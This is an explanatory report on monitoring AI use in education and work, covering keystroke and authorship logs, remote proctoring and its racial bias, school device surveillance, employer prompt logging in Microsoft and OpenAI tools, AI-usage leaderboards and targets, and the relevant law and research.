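The simplest record is a version history. It can show that 600 words appeared within a minute, but not whether they came from a chatbot or from the student's own notes. Authorship-tracking tools also record the origin of each passage. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) describes one such tool, a code editor add-on called Provena. It marks each part of a student's program as typed, pasted, inserted by the editor or changed in other software, and lets the instructor replay how the file grew. The most detailed record is a keystroke log, which contains every key press and its exact time.

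People who are composing pause to think and revise, while people who are copying mostly type straight through. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) measured this difference by paying workers to retype 500 argumentative essays that other online workers had written before ChatGPT's release.

| Average per essay | Composed | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (counting those over 0.2 seconds) | 1.6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
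| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of everything typed | 82% | 95% |

A program trained on 65 measures of this kind classified 297 of 300 test essays correctly. The three errors included honest work with almost no insertions. Crossley and colleagues suggest that such writers may plan their sentences before typing them, so the program can misclassify their work as copied.

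This was an easy test because the workers had to copy word for word, whereas a student can change a chatbot's answer while retyping it. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had students answer questions unaided and then with ChatGPT. One group retyped ChatGPT's answers and another paraphrased them. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of assisted answers caught. A perfect score is 100 per cent.

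The best model scored 91 per cent on retyped answers, and the three models scored between 76 and 87 per cent on paraphrased ones. When Mehta and colleagues trained the models on some collections of typing and tested them on others, the scores were mostly lower, ranging from 54 to 88 per cent. That test is closer to what a school would face, since a commercial product would normally be trained on other people's typing. Everyone in the ChatGPT experiments wrote unaided first, so practice may explain some of the difference the models detected.

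*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) starts from the idea that people slow down at complex passages when composing but keep a steadier pace when copying. In a test on typing by 4,971 writers, a model given one composed text and one copied text at random would correctly tell which was which about 83 per cent of the time. Condrey works for a company called Writerslogic, yet the result is much more modest than the 99 per cent from 2024.

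A pupil's earlier writing records may be a poor baseline for checking a new essay. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, examined 8,576 classroom writing sessions by 423 American pupils in grades 7 and 8. Most measures varied a great deal from one task to the next for the same pupil, and only a few measures of typing speed within and around words were even moderately stable. A pupil who revised heavily on one essay and hardly at all on the next may have had a different kind of assignment.

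### Pasted text and ordinary help

Pasting is much easier to see than retyping. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, used records of 1,447 writing sessions in which people could accept suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. They also used 219 records from programmers, some of whom had used an AI assistant. They had no real examples of students pasting whole answers, so they simulated 550. In the writing simulations, one to three pasted blocks made up at least 90 per cent of the document, and light editing followed.

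Davalos and Zhang's model caught nearly all the simulated pasting and mistook only one real writing session and one real programming record for pasting. But they had designed the simulation around large, sudden blocks of text, so the model was detecting a pattern they had put there. When they simulated a student who pasted in smaller chunks, the model caught 82.5 per cent. They accept that a student who retyped the text at a natural pace would escape any method based only on timing.

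The model was poor at distinguishing writers who accepted several AI suggestions from those who accepted few or none. Davalos and Zhang consider this desirable because many teachers allow such help. But it also means a student could build most of an essay from a chatbot's sentences, a few at a time, without triggering an alert. In sessions where people used the suggestions, about 93 per cent of the characters the AI generated stayed in the final text.

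Davalos and Zhang also tried a simple rule that flagged any burst of more than 511 characters, roughly 90 words, without a two-second pause. It caught 97 per cent of the simulated pasting and flagged 1.7 per cent of the real sessions. As with AI detectors, the share of flags that are right depends partly on how common the behaviour is. If 2 per cent of a school's essays were pasted in and those rates held, only about 54 per cent of the flags would be right.

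The advantage of a writing record is that the student can explain what it shows. Davalos and Zhang list innocent reasons for a sudden block of text: the student drafted in another program, dictated, worked offline or pasted in the teacher's template. The student can often prove the explanation by opening the other file. Software that analyzes the record automatically lacks this context. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier programming course in which a plagiarism check on keystroke logs flagged nearly every file, because the assignments began with code that students had to paste in.

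Even a complete record shows only how the words entered the document. Like a detector, it can miss a student who writes up a chatbot's argument, because the pauses and corrections will be genuine. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a writing platform with built-in logs, proposes comparing the record with the writer's declared AI use. This is more realistic than judging whether the record looks human, but it still misses the use of a chatbot on another device.

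### How students react to being recorded

Tran and colleagues surveyed students on an introductory programming course that required Provena and banned generative AI. Ten per cent of each homework mark depended on whether the tool had collected a log. Of the 73 students whose answers they analysed, 70 per cent said they would be happy to keep using it if it had no bugs. Only 22 per cent felt pressure from the recording, but half worried that their normal habits might be mistaken for suspicious behaviour.

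Many students didn't know what the tool recorded. Some thought it only counted keystrokes and described pressing the space bar to reach the minimum. Others worried that a correct first attempt would look like cheating, while one had the opposite worry and "felt like I needed to be right the first time". That pressure is bad for learning, because beginners need to try things that may not work.

About half the students surveyed said Provena deterred them from getting unauthorised help, but 60 per cent still thought their classmates got such help at least fairly often. The instructors did not use the records to accuse anyone that term, so the survey can't show how students would feel after a few disciplinary cases. Fewer than half of the class took part, and one of the researchers, Price, designed Provena.

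### Remote proctoring

Remote proctoring software monitors students who take exams at home. It may use the webcam to check that the student's face stays in view, and track eye movements, mouse movements and browsing. A locked browser stops the student from opening other programs or websites during the exam. Institutions add a camera partly because the student could still ask a chatbot on a phone.

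If proctoring software can't find a student's face on camera, it may flag the session for an instructor to review, even though the student hasn't moved. *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, a 2021 article, reports a test by a researcher named Satheesan of face-detection models linked to Proctorio, a proctoring company. The models did poorly on every group. They missed 41 per cent of images containing Middle Eastern faces, 40 per cent of those with white faces and 33 per cent of those with Latinx faces, and did worst on Black faces. These rates are for single images, not the share of exams the software would flag, and the models may have changed since.

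*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined flags from real exams at the University of Louisville. The software was more likely to flag students with darker skin for review, especially women with the darkest skin. A reviewer can dismiss a mistaken flag, but this doesn't help a student who can't start the exam. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes Areeb Khan, a law student whom the program Examplify could not identify in 2020. The stated reason was "poor lighting". He tried again in his bathroom, the brightest room in his flat, and suspected that the real problem was his dark skin.

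There is less evidence about how much cheating proctoring prevents. Security researchers who took apart the exam software used by most ranked American law schools found that a dishonest student could easily get round its protections. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, discuss a case in which a Brown University professor suspected AI use on take-home midterms and held the final exam in person. According to one of the press reports they cite, only two students scored within 10 per cent of their midterm mark. Widespread cheating could explain that, but so could a harder exam or the loss of notes and extra time. The case also compares take-home exams with an in-person one, so it can't show how much cheating webcam proctoring would have prevented.

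Students tend to dislike online proctoring. Tran and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which most students who had taken proctored online exams found the tracking of their mouse, gaze and browsing unnecessary and distracting. Students whose faces the software has trouble detecting also fear that it will lock them out if they move out of perfect light. Such anxiety could lower an honest student's mark even if nobody reviews the recording.

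### The ruling on room scans

Some proctors ask students to sweep the camera around the room before an exam to show that no notes or helpers are present. In February 2021, Cleveland State University in Ohio asked a student named Ogletree to do this before a chemistry exam. Ogletree objected because tax documents were in the room, but complied, according to ABA Journal's *University that scanned student's room during remote test violated Fourth Amendment*.

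Ogletree sued, and in August 2022 federal judge Philip Calabrese ruled that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. He found that Ogletree's privacy at home outweighed the university's interest in preventing cheating. The final order in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022) permanently barred the university from violating Ogletree's rights in this way.

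The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* explains that Calabrese's reasoning depended on Cleveland State being a public institution, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government. A private university isn't bound in the same way. The order protected one student, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. According to Robinson's legal commentary on the case, the ruling also left room for less intrusive methods, such as locked browsers and software that looks for suspicious movements. A university could therefore obey the ruling and still use the face detection that causes so many problems.

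### Scanning what pupils type

Many American schools also scan what pupils type on school laptops and accounts, mainly to find signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. The same software can reveal that a pupil asked a chatbot to write an essay. Gaggle, one of the largest companies selling this software, covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times.

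*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examines the websites of 14 companies that monitor students online for schools. Twelve advertised monitoring around the clock, including outside school. Ten used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who checked the flags. Alerts normally go to school officials, though two companies offered a crisis service whose staff could contact the police at their own discretion.

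Device monitoring increasingly covers chatbot conversations. Securly, another monitoring company, analysed nearly 1.2 million exchanges between pupils and AI tools from December 2025 to February 2026, according to Education Week (2026). It classed about one in five as problematic, a category that included cheating, bullying and self-harm. It red-flagged one in 50 for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, which is about 24,000 exchanges, or 18 per district on average. These figures measure how often Securly flagged exchanges, not how often the flags were correct, and the company has a commercial interest in reporting problems.

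The best figure on false alarms comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Two-thirds were "nonissues", according to Futurism. A district might accept that ratio if the remaining 400 or so included a child in danger. In one understandable mistake, Gaggle alerted a school because a pupil wrote "gonna die" after running a fitness test in Crocs, according to Deepfake Watch.

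The consequences of an alert depend on the school and the law. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to WUWF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). Some of those pupils may have needed urgent help, but the figures don't show how many. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans after classmates teased her about her tan. Her mother says that police arrested and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in jail, according to UNB's *Students face arrests and office calls over AI surveillance false alarms*. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment" (Fortune, 2025). But Tennessee requires schools to report threats of violence to the police, so if software finds more jokes like this, schools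 will report more of them.

Schools also use these systems for discipline. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 78 per cent of teachers at schools with monitoring software said it had helped identify pupils for discipline, while 54 per cent said it had connected pupils with a counsellor or similar help. Thirteen per cent of pupils at such schools said the software had outed them or an LGBTQ pupil they knew, according to Education Week (2022). The survey is old, but Laird and colleagues still described the technology as ubiquitous and the harms as persistent in a 2025 report for the same organisation.

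Collecting so much material is itself risky. When the Associated Press and The Seattle Times asked one district for records, it accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted pupil documents, Newsday reports. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. Schools are accepting these risks even though O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the software keeps pupils safer.

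### Comparison with text detectors

| Method | Strength of evidence | Intrusion | Main cost | Who is at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Often right about the wording, but offers nothing to check it against | The finished text | A licence, and time to investigate flags | People whose text AI has edited and, with some products, second-language writers |
| Writing record | Good for large pastes, weaker for retyping | Drafts, and sometimes every keystroke | Teachers' time | People who dictate, draft elsewhere or revise little |
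| Remote proctoring | Weak until someone reviews the recording | Face, movements and sometimes the room | Software and reviewers | Students with darker skin or poor lighting |
| Device monitoring | Strong on what a pupil typed, weak on what it meant | Private messages and searches, often day and night | Software and staff to sort alerts | Pupils whose only computer belongs to the school |

Writing records compare well with AI detectors as evidence, but a teacher who spends five minutes on each of 100 records needs more than eight hours, while a detector takes seconds. Davalos and Zhang point out that the records can be easy to collect, since programs that save automatically already capture enough detail to show large pastes. A school could keep these records without logging every keystroke and open them only when there is a specific concern. That concern would have to come from something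 other than the records, most obviously a detector's flag, which can be wrong.

### Voluntary and compulsory records

The strongest argument for keeping records of the writing process is that they protect honest people. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the case of Jerry Falade, whose first crime novel attracted a two-book offer reported at more than two million dollars. Readers of the manuscript said it looked AI-written, and Falade's agents withdrew it because they could no longer establish how he had written it. Falade denies using AI. A good set of drafts might have settled the matter within days, as drafts have for some students at hearings.

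Some students in the Provena survey saw the same benefit, and one wrote that "if I ever got accused of cheating I could prove I didn't". *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible* (Gortmaker, 2026) adds an educational argument. It warns that moving essays into the classroom has serious drawbacks, especially for advanced writing, and recommends software that displays the writing process so that it can be discussed. If this works, students can still do assignments that take weeks of reading and revision.

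An objection to voluntary records is that they soon become compulsory. If 25 students in a class of 30 submit their version histories, the teacher will start to wonder about the other five, who may have written by hand, shared a computer or just wanted privacy. Once those students realise this, they have little choice but to submit one too. This can happen without any change to the rules, though some institutions also require records outright. Provena was compulsory from the start of the course that Tran and colleagues studied, and Mehta and colleagues propose that students submit their keystroke logs with their work as proof of authorship.

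The records can still be useful, but this means a university should judge a voluntary scheme as if it were compulsory. Davalos and Zhang set sensible conditions. Students should know in advance what the software logs and see the same timeline as the teacher, a flag should only start a discussion, and someone should measure false alarms for different groups before the tool is used. A university could add a rule that a missing record never counts against a student, though a teacher who has just read records from 29 students may find it hard to ignore that the thirtieth has none.

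## How do employers track what staff do with AI?

Some employers track AI use to restrict it, mainly to protect confidential data. Others want staff to use AI more, so they count prompts, rank people and include AI use in performance reviews. A company can do both with the same software. *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a product from the security company NordLayer that finds unapproved chatbots and shows who is using the licences the company pays for.

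### Finding unapproved tools

When an employee opens a free chatbot on a work laptop, the company's network equipment can record the site's address, and security software can compare it with a list of known AI services. These records show who visited the site and roughly how much data they sent, but normally not the text, because the connection is encrypted. A browser that the company manages can capture the text before encrypting it.

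Data loss prevention software uses the same access to stop sensitive material from leaving the organisation. It might check each prompt for bank card numbers or passages from a document labelled confidential, then warn the employee or block the prompt.

Microsoft sells both functions as part of Purview, its compliance software. An employer can pay extra for Microsoft to log the use of outside AI services detected through the network or browser and keep the records for 180 days. If the employer also turns on content capture, it can keep the prompts and answers from the public versions of ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek, according to Microsoft. Using a personal account on a work computer therefore doesn't guarantee privacy. Microsoft tells administrators that "end users are not affected" by the logging, which presumably means that it doesn't interrupt their work, so they may not notice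 it.

An employee can still get around a block by photographing the screen and asking the same question on a personal phone. A block works best when the employer also offers an approved tool that meets employees' needs.

### What happens to a prompt

Approved tools keep much fuller records. If an employee opens a redundancy plan in Word and asks Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise it, Microsoft's software makes two separate records.

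One is an entry in the audit log. It records the employee, the time, the program and the files Copilot opened, along with any confidentiality label on those files. It records whether the prompt looked like an attempt to get round the model's safety rules. It contains reference numbers for the prompt and the answer but not their text. The log is on by default for business customers, according to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), an IT specialist's guide.

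The other record is a copy of the text of the conversation, which goes into a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox. The employee can't normally open this folder, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery, a set of tools for gathering evidence in lawsuits and investigations. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes the search. The investigator selects the mailbox, filters for Copilot activity and adds dates or keywords. One option adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match, and another collects the files that the conversation refers to.

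Prompts also turn up in general searches of a mailbox unless the investigator excludes them. Someone investigating an employee's emails could therefore find months of questions to Copilot without looking for them.

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the employer's copy. If an employer keeps prompts for 30 days and an employee deletes one after ten, compliance staff can still find it until shortly after the 30 days end. Even a policy of deleting prompts after one day can take 16 days to remove them. A legal hold, which preserves evidence for a case, prevents permanent deletion for as long as it lasts. When an employee leaves, prompts covered by a retention policy stay searchable in an inactive mailbox.

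OpenAI provides similar records for ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations, and ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities. Employees can lock a chat with a PIN, but the employer's logs still include it, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. A university that gives students ChatGPT Edu can obtain the same logs, so it could in principle check a suspected student's prompts directly.

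| Record | What it contains | How long it lasts | Who can search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit log | User, time, program and files, but no text | 180 days by default | Staff with an audit role |
| Copilot mailbox copy | Prompts and answers | Set by the employer's retention policy and any legal hold | Compliance staff with eDiscovery access |
| ChatGPT compliance logs | Conversations, including locked ones | 30 days, or longer if the organisation downloads them | People or software authorised by a workspace owner |

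Line managers are not on this list. They would normally have to ask someone in compliance or IT, which limits casual snooping, though only weakly in a small firm where the manager also handles both.

### Has anyone been disciplined over a prompt?

*Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026), written at the end of September, reports that no employer has been shown to have read what an employee typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplined them for it. It may still have happened, because most disciplinary cases stay private unless the employee goes to court, and a warning over a prompt would seldom get that far.

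In the closest case Illingworth describes, the telecoms company BT reviewed three months of Microsoft Teams messages after a single report of misuse at its contact centre in Dundee, and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal and received £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had "a completely closed mind". Microsoft stores copies of Copilot prompts in much the same way as Teams messages, so an employer could search those too. People may be franker with a chatbot than with colleagues, for instance when they ask about an illness or how to word a complaint about their manager.

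A worker's AI use can count against them even if no one logged it. Illingworth also describes a woman who brought a sexual harassment claim in London without a lawyer and used ChatGPT to write her witness statement because English was not her first language. The other side cited her use of ChatGPT as one of its objections.

### Counting AI use

Employers that want staff to use AI more mostly measure how much they use it. OpenAI shows administrators the share of staff who have started using ChatGPT, the number active each week and the messages sent per active user, alongside typical figures for the industry. The data can also cover individuals. *Does AI use improve employee performance scores*, a guide from the workplace analytics company Worklytics, describes an export with a row for each named user, including their total messages and last active day. Since June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise administrators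 have also been able to see how much each person consumes by product and model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces enhanced usage analytics, AI spending controls for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage analytics for Enterprise plans* describes a dashboard that lists the "top members by chats".

OpenAI advises administrators to use industry comparisons to decide what to investigate, "not to auto-judge performance", but a spreadsheet of names and message counts makes it very easy to judge staff automatically.

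Whether an employer counts messages or tokens can change which employee ranks as the heaviest user of AI. AI companies meter use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An employee who uploads a 200-page contract and asks one question has sent one message but used more than 100,000 tokens. A colleague who asks 50 short, separate questions has sent 50 messages but probably used far fewer tokens, and neither count measures whose work was more useful.

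Meta's unofficial leaderboard is the best-known example of a token ranking. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), which draws on American press reports, says an employee built it. It covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave the leaders titles. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user alone used about 281 billion. That user averaged more than 100,000 tokens a second, so nearly all of the usage must have come from automated agents. At list prices, the top user's tokens would have cost about $1.4 million, though Meta may have paid much less. The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it. Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor the chief technology officer, who had urged engineers to use AI without a limit, was in the top 250.

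Meta's management had separately told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 performance reviews. Amazon also ranked staff by their activity on its AI platform. Huxiu reports that staff raised their scores by running pointless tasks, and that the company shut the ranking down. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) treats the ranking as a warning to other employers. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast also grades employees on AI in their reviews, but gives no credit for time saved.

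### A target of 200 prompts a month

The best evidence on usage targets comes from a medical-device company in China, where researchers obtained the full text of every prompt (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *When Less Is More*). The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff in March 2025, but only 14.8 per cent tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and repeat offenders would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

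The requirement brought in new users. Another 31.2 per cent of staff tried the assistant in April and 9.1 per cent in May, but nearly half had still never used it. Those who used it kept close track of their query counts. Twelve per cent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent submitted no more than 220, with a rush at the end of each month. Thirty-one per cent of all queries were exact repeats of the same person's earlier queries or unrelated to work. The true share of padding was probably higher, because the researchers didn't count reworded questions as repeats.

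In July the company halved the target after staff complained that it took too much time. Local branches adopted the change at different times, and some never did, so Gong and colleagues could compare staff under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut the average number of queries by 29 a month. About 90 per cent of the drop was in repeated and off-task queries. The fall in useful ones was too small to distinguish from zero. Sales per salesperson rose.

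Headquarters was managing by the total and had not looked at the queries before lowering the target, though it already held a log that would have exposed the padding within weeks. Reading the log would not have taken long. Gong and colleagues used a language model to sort the queries by how closely they related to the employee's job, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers in a check of 1,000 queries. An employer could do the same with its own staff's prompts, so their volume no longer keeps them private in practice.

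### Usage counts and layoffs

Some people may have lost their jobs partly because they used AI too little, but this is only an allegation so far. In July 2026, 26 employees sued Meta over its plan to lay off about 8,000 people. They claim that Meta chose whom to lay off partly by using token-usage dashboards, keystroke and activity data, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. They argue that people on leave can't build up scores on these measures and that Meta made no allowance for this.

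Meta replied that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. But a manager who made the final choice may still have looked at a token count. If that count is a running total, someone who uses AI at the same rate as a colleague but takes three months' leave will finish the year with a total a quarter lower. Dividing by days worked would correct for the leave, but not for a disability that makes someone work more slowly.

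### Detectors in hiring and commissioned work

Job applicants and freelancers write outside the employer's systems, so the employer has no log of their work and may turn to an AI-text detector. Companies seldom publish how they screen applications, so it is hard to tell how many use detectors. In 2024 the technology site Gizmodo interviewed freelance writers who said they had lost work because detectors flagged articles they had written themselves. A client can stop sending work at any time, so a freelancer may have no procedure for appealing.

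Admissions essays are the closest comparison for what a recruiter would find by running cover letters through an AI detector. If the recruiter's applicants resembled those Isley and colleagues studied in 2025, rejecting everyone GPTZero flagged would eliminate more than half of them. Cover letters are often shorter than those essays, which makes the flags less reliable. Rejecting applicants because of these flags makes even less sense at a company that will grade the person it hires on using AI.

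### Notice and consent in the United States

American law mostly allows employers to monitor their own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting electronic messages, but it makes exceptions for consent and, within limits, for the organisation that provides the system. Employers usually get consent by having staff sign a computer-use policy. Several states also require notice. In New York, private employers that monitor email or internet use must tell new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and display a notice. Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules. A general statement that the company may monitor internet use can satisfy such a law without mentioning chatbots, and an employee who refuses to be monitored has no right to keep the job.

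California's privacy law gives employees of larger businesses the right to know what personal information their employer collects and to request a copy, which could include their prompts.

Other laws limit what an employer can do with the information. The federal laws that Ortutay and Olson list in the Meta case protect people who take leave, are pregnant or have a disability. Such laws can make it illegal to base a layoff on a usage count, even if the employer collected the count legally.

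Monitoring notices also give staff little information about where their data goes. Some common monitoring programs have passed workers' names, email addresses and other details to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it, according to an investigation described in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). An employer that installs such software to prevent leaks could therefore expose its workers' personal details.

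### Data protection and works councils in Europe

In Europe, employers must not only notify staff but also have a lawful basis under the GDPR for logging identifiable prompts, as with student essays. Consent rarely qualifies because employees can't freely refuse their employer. Employers usually rely on a legitimate interest instead, such as security, and must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate for that purpose. Logging prompts to stop customer data from leaking is easier to defend than reading everyone's prompts to see who is looking for another job. Staff can also request a copy of their own data.

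The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) on the case of an engineer whose company dismissed him after reading personal messages on an account he had opened for work. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. It also found that a ban on personal use did not remove his right to privacy altogether. The same reasoning should apply to a personal question typed into a work chatbot.

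In some countries, elected works councils can also block or shape monitoring. German law gives them a say over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed. An enterprise account with searchable prompts would need the works council's agreement, even though it protects company data better than private accounts do.

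Britain has not yet decided whether to tighten its rules. A government consultation on workplace monitoring closed on 30 September 2026. Illingworth lists the options as a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before introducing the technology, or guidance without legal force.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes many uses of AI in work and education as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating workers' performance, marking students and monitoring tests for cheating. Companies that supply such systems must manage their risks and document how they work. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and must assign people to oversee it.

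These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also largely exempts systems already in use by 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for state schools.

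Since 2 February 2025, employers and educational institutions have been banned from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Exam software that used a webcam to judge whether a student looked nervous would normally be illegal.

Much of the monitoring described here may fall outside the high-risk rules even after 2027, because a plain log of prompts or a table of message counts is not an AI system. A language model that sorted each employee's prompts and graded the employee on the result would probably be covered, because its purpose would be to evaluate workers. AI-text detectors are a less clear case. One used to filter job applications fits the high-risk description well, but one used on essays written at home may not, because such an essay is not obviously a "test".

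An employer can use a general-purpose chatbot to rank staff even if nobody designed it for that. Under draft guidance from the European Commission, suppliers of such systems should either consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts or meet the stricter duties, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A manager who pastes a team's usage figures into a chatbot and asks whom to dismiss may therefore be breaking the supplier's terms.

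## What does monitoring do to staff?

Monitored employees are slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied than others, and research has found no reliable gain in their performance. Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of monitoring, so applying it to chatbot logs takes some inference. Research has also found that colleagues trust people less when they admit to using AI, yet some employers rank staff by how much they use it.

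### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover electronic monitoring at work in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 70 samples, many of which probably overlap with the first set. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

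| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Rule-breaking and similar conduct | Not reported | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small. In a company that monitors 100 of its 200 employees, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 of the monitored employees are more stressed than the company's median employee, compared with 46 of the unmonitored ones. With a correlation of 0.19, the numbers would be about 58 and 42.

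The performance result matters most to employers, since performance is a common reason for monitoring. The interval Siegel and colleagues found allows for at most a tiny average gain. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain in performance on core tasks (0.11), but it disappeared from the version of their analysis they later published. The correlation between monitoring and performance also varies, from about −0.18 to 0.28 across most settings by the 2020 estimate, so monitoring may help in some workplaces and do harm in others.

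It is less certain that monitoring causes the stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in field studies but zero in laboratory studies. They conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect. This is plausible, because a student putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes has no job to lose. But nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, while most of the field studies only compared monitored workers with others or asked people how closely their employer watched them. Much of the field research took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful anyway, so the stronger correlation could partly reflect the kinds of jobs that employers monitor.

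### What makes monitoring easier to accept

In the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, employees who knew more about the monitoring had more favourable attitudes to work (0.24) and thought they were treated more fairly (0.22). Having some control over how and when the monitoring happened had a similar association with attitudes. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22).

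Only two samples had tested whether openness reduces stress, too few to show that it does. Stress was about equally common whether the software recorded people's tasks or their location and behaviour, and whether it collected data continuously or now and then.

The benefit of telling staff why they are monitored seems to depend on the reason given, though employers are usually advised to state one. Attitudes were clearly negative when employers said they were monitoring to judge performance or prevent losses (−0.20), and slightly positive when the stated reason was safety or administration (0.05), though the second figure comes from only three samples. Siegel and colleagues compared monitoring for performance with unexplained monitoring. Satisfaction and stress were both a little lower when monitoring was unexplained, but the differences were too uncertain to interpret.

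Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was more strongly correlated with stress and lower satisfaction when the system gave employees feedback. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it, and the correlation with satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without it. Satisfaction was also lower where employees had a performance target, and there was no sign that they performed better.

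The feedback comparison was exploratory, and neither team had enough studies of monitoring meant only to help people improve. A private note suggesting a better way to phrase a prompt may have quite different effects from a weekly score. But a dashboard that shows employees how their AI use compares with a target combines the two features associated with the lowest satisfaction.

### Do monitored employees break more rules?

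Employers also monitor staff to stop misconduct, but some evidence links monitoring to more misconduct. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, stealing office equipment and deliberately working slowly. This could be because employers with badly behaved staff buy more monitoring software.

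Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance while they completed some tasks, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The employees who thought they were under surveillance cheated more, and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for what they do.

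The effect was weaker when people felt fairly treated. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants who had been treated well cheated less. Thiel and colleagues recommend giving staff a say in what the employer monitors and access to their own data. The experiment didn't test either recommendation, but both fit Ravid and colleagues' findings about control.

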